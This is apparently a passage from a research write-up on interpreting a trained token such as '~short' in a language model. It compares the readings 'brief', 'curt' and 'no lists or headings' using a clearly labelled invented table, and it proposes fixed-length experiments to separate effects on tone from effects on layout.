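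Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word on short answers. Its condensed description asks for concise answers, but also for a neutral tone and no "empathy or sentiment", which sounds more like "curt". On length, the description closed 110% of the gap, but answers produced with it averaged 22.6 words, compared with 54.0 for the new word and 90.1 for the training data. The description may have exaggerated the behaviour or described a different one. Park and colleagues checked that their short answers were still accurate and relevant, with a median score of 9 out of 10, but that check didn't cover tone or layout.

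We can start by plugging in a phrase for each possibility and measuring several properties. These numbers are invented:

| Request | Words | Warmth (1–10) | Lists and headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 7 | 10 |
| "~short" | 50 | 3 | 0 |
| "brief but friendly" | 55 | 6 | 0 |
| "curt" | 45 | 3 | 0 |
| "without lists or headings" | 250 | 7 | 0 |

In this example, "curt" is the best reading of the new word. It reproduces 102% of the word's effect on length and 100% of its effect on warmth. "Brief but friendly" reproduces 98% of the effect on length, so word count can't be used to tell the two readings apart, but it reproduces only 25% of the effect on warmth. Leaving out lists and headings accounts for only 20% of the effect on length.

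Holding the length fixed best separates the three possibilities. We would ask for "a 200-word ~short answer" and compare it with an ordinary 200-word answer to the same question. If the word means only "brief", the two should be much alike. If it means "curt", the ~short answer should be colder. If the model has learned a formatting habit, the lists and headings should disappear while the tone stays friendly. Some of the questions should call for warmth, such as a request for advice after a bereavement, because a curt answer about the boiling point of water looks much like a brief one.

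The model might write 50 words despite the number requested. That would show the word has a strong effect on length, but we would still have to separate its effect on tone from its effect on layout. We could then ask for "a warm ~short answer" and "a ~short answer as a list", and see which request the word keeps the model from following.
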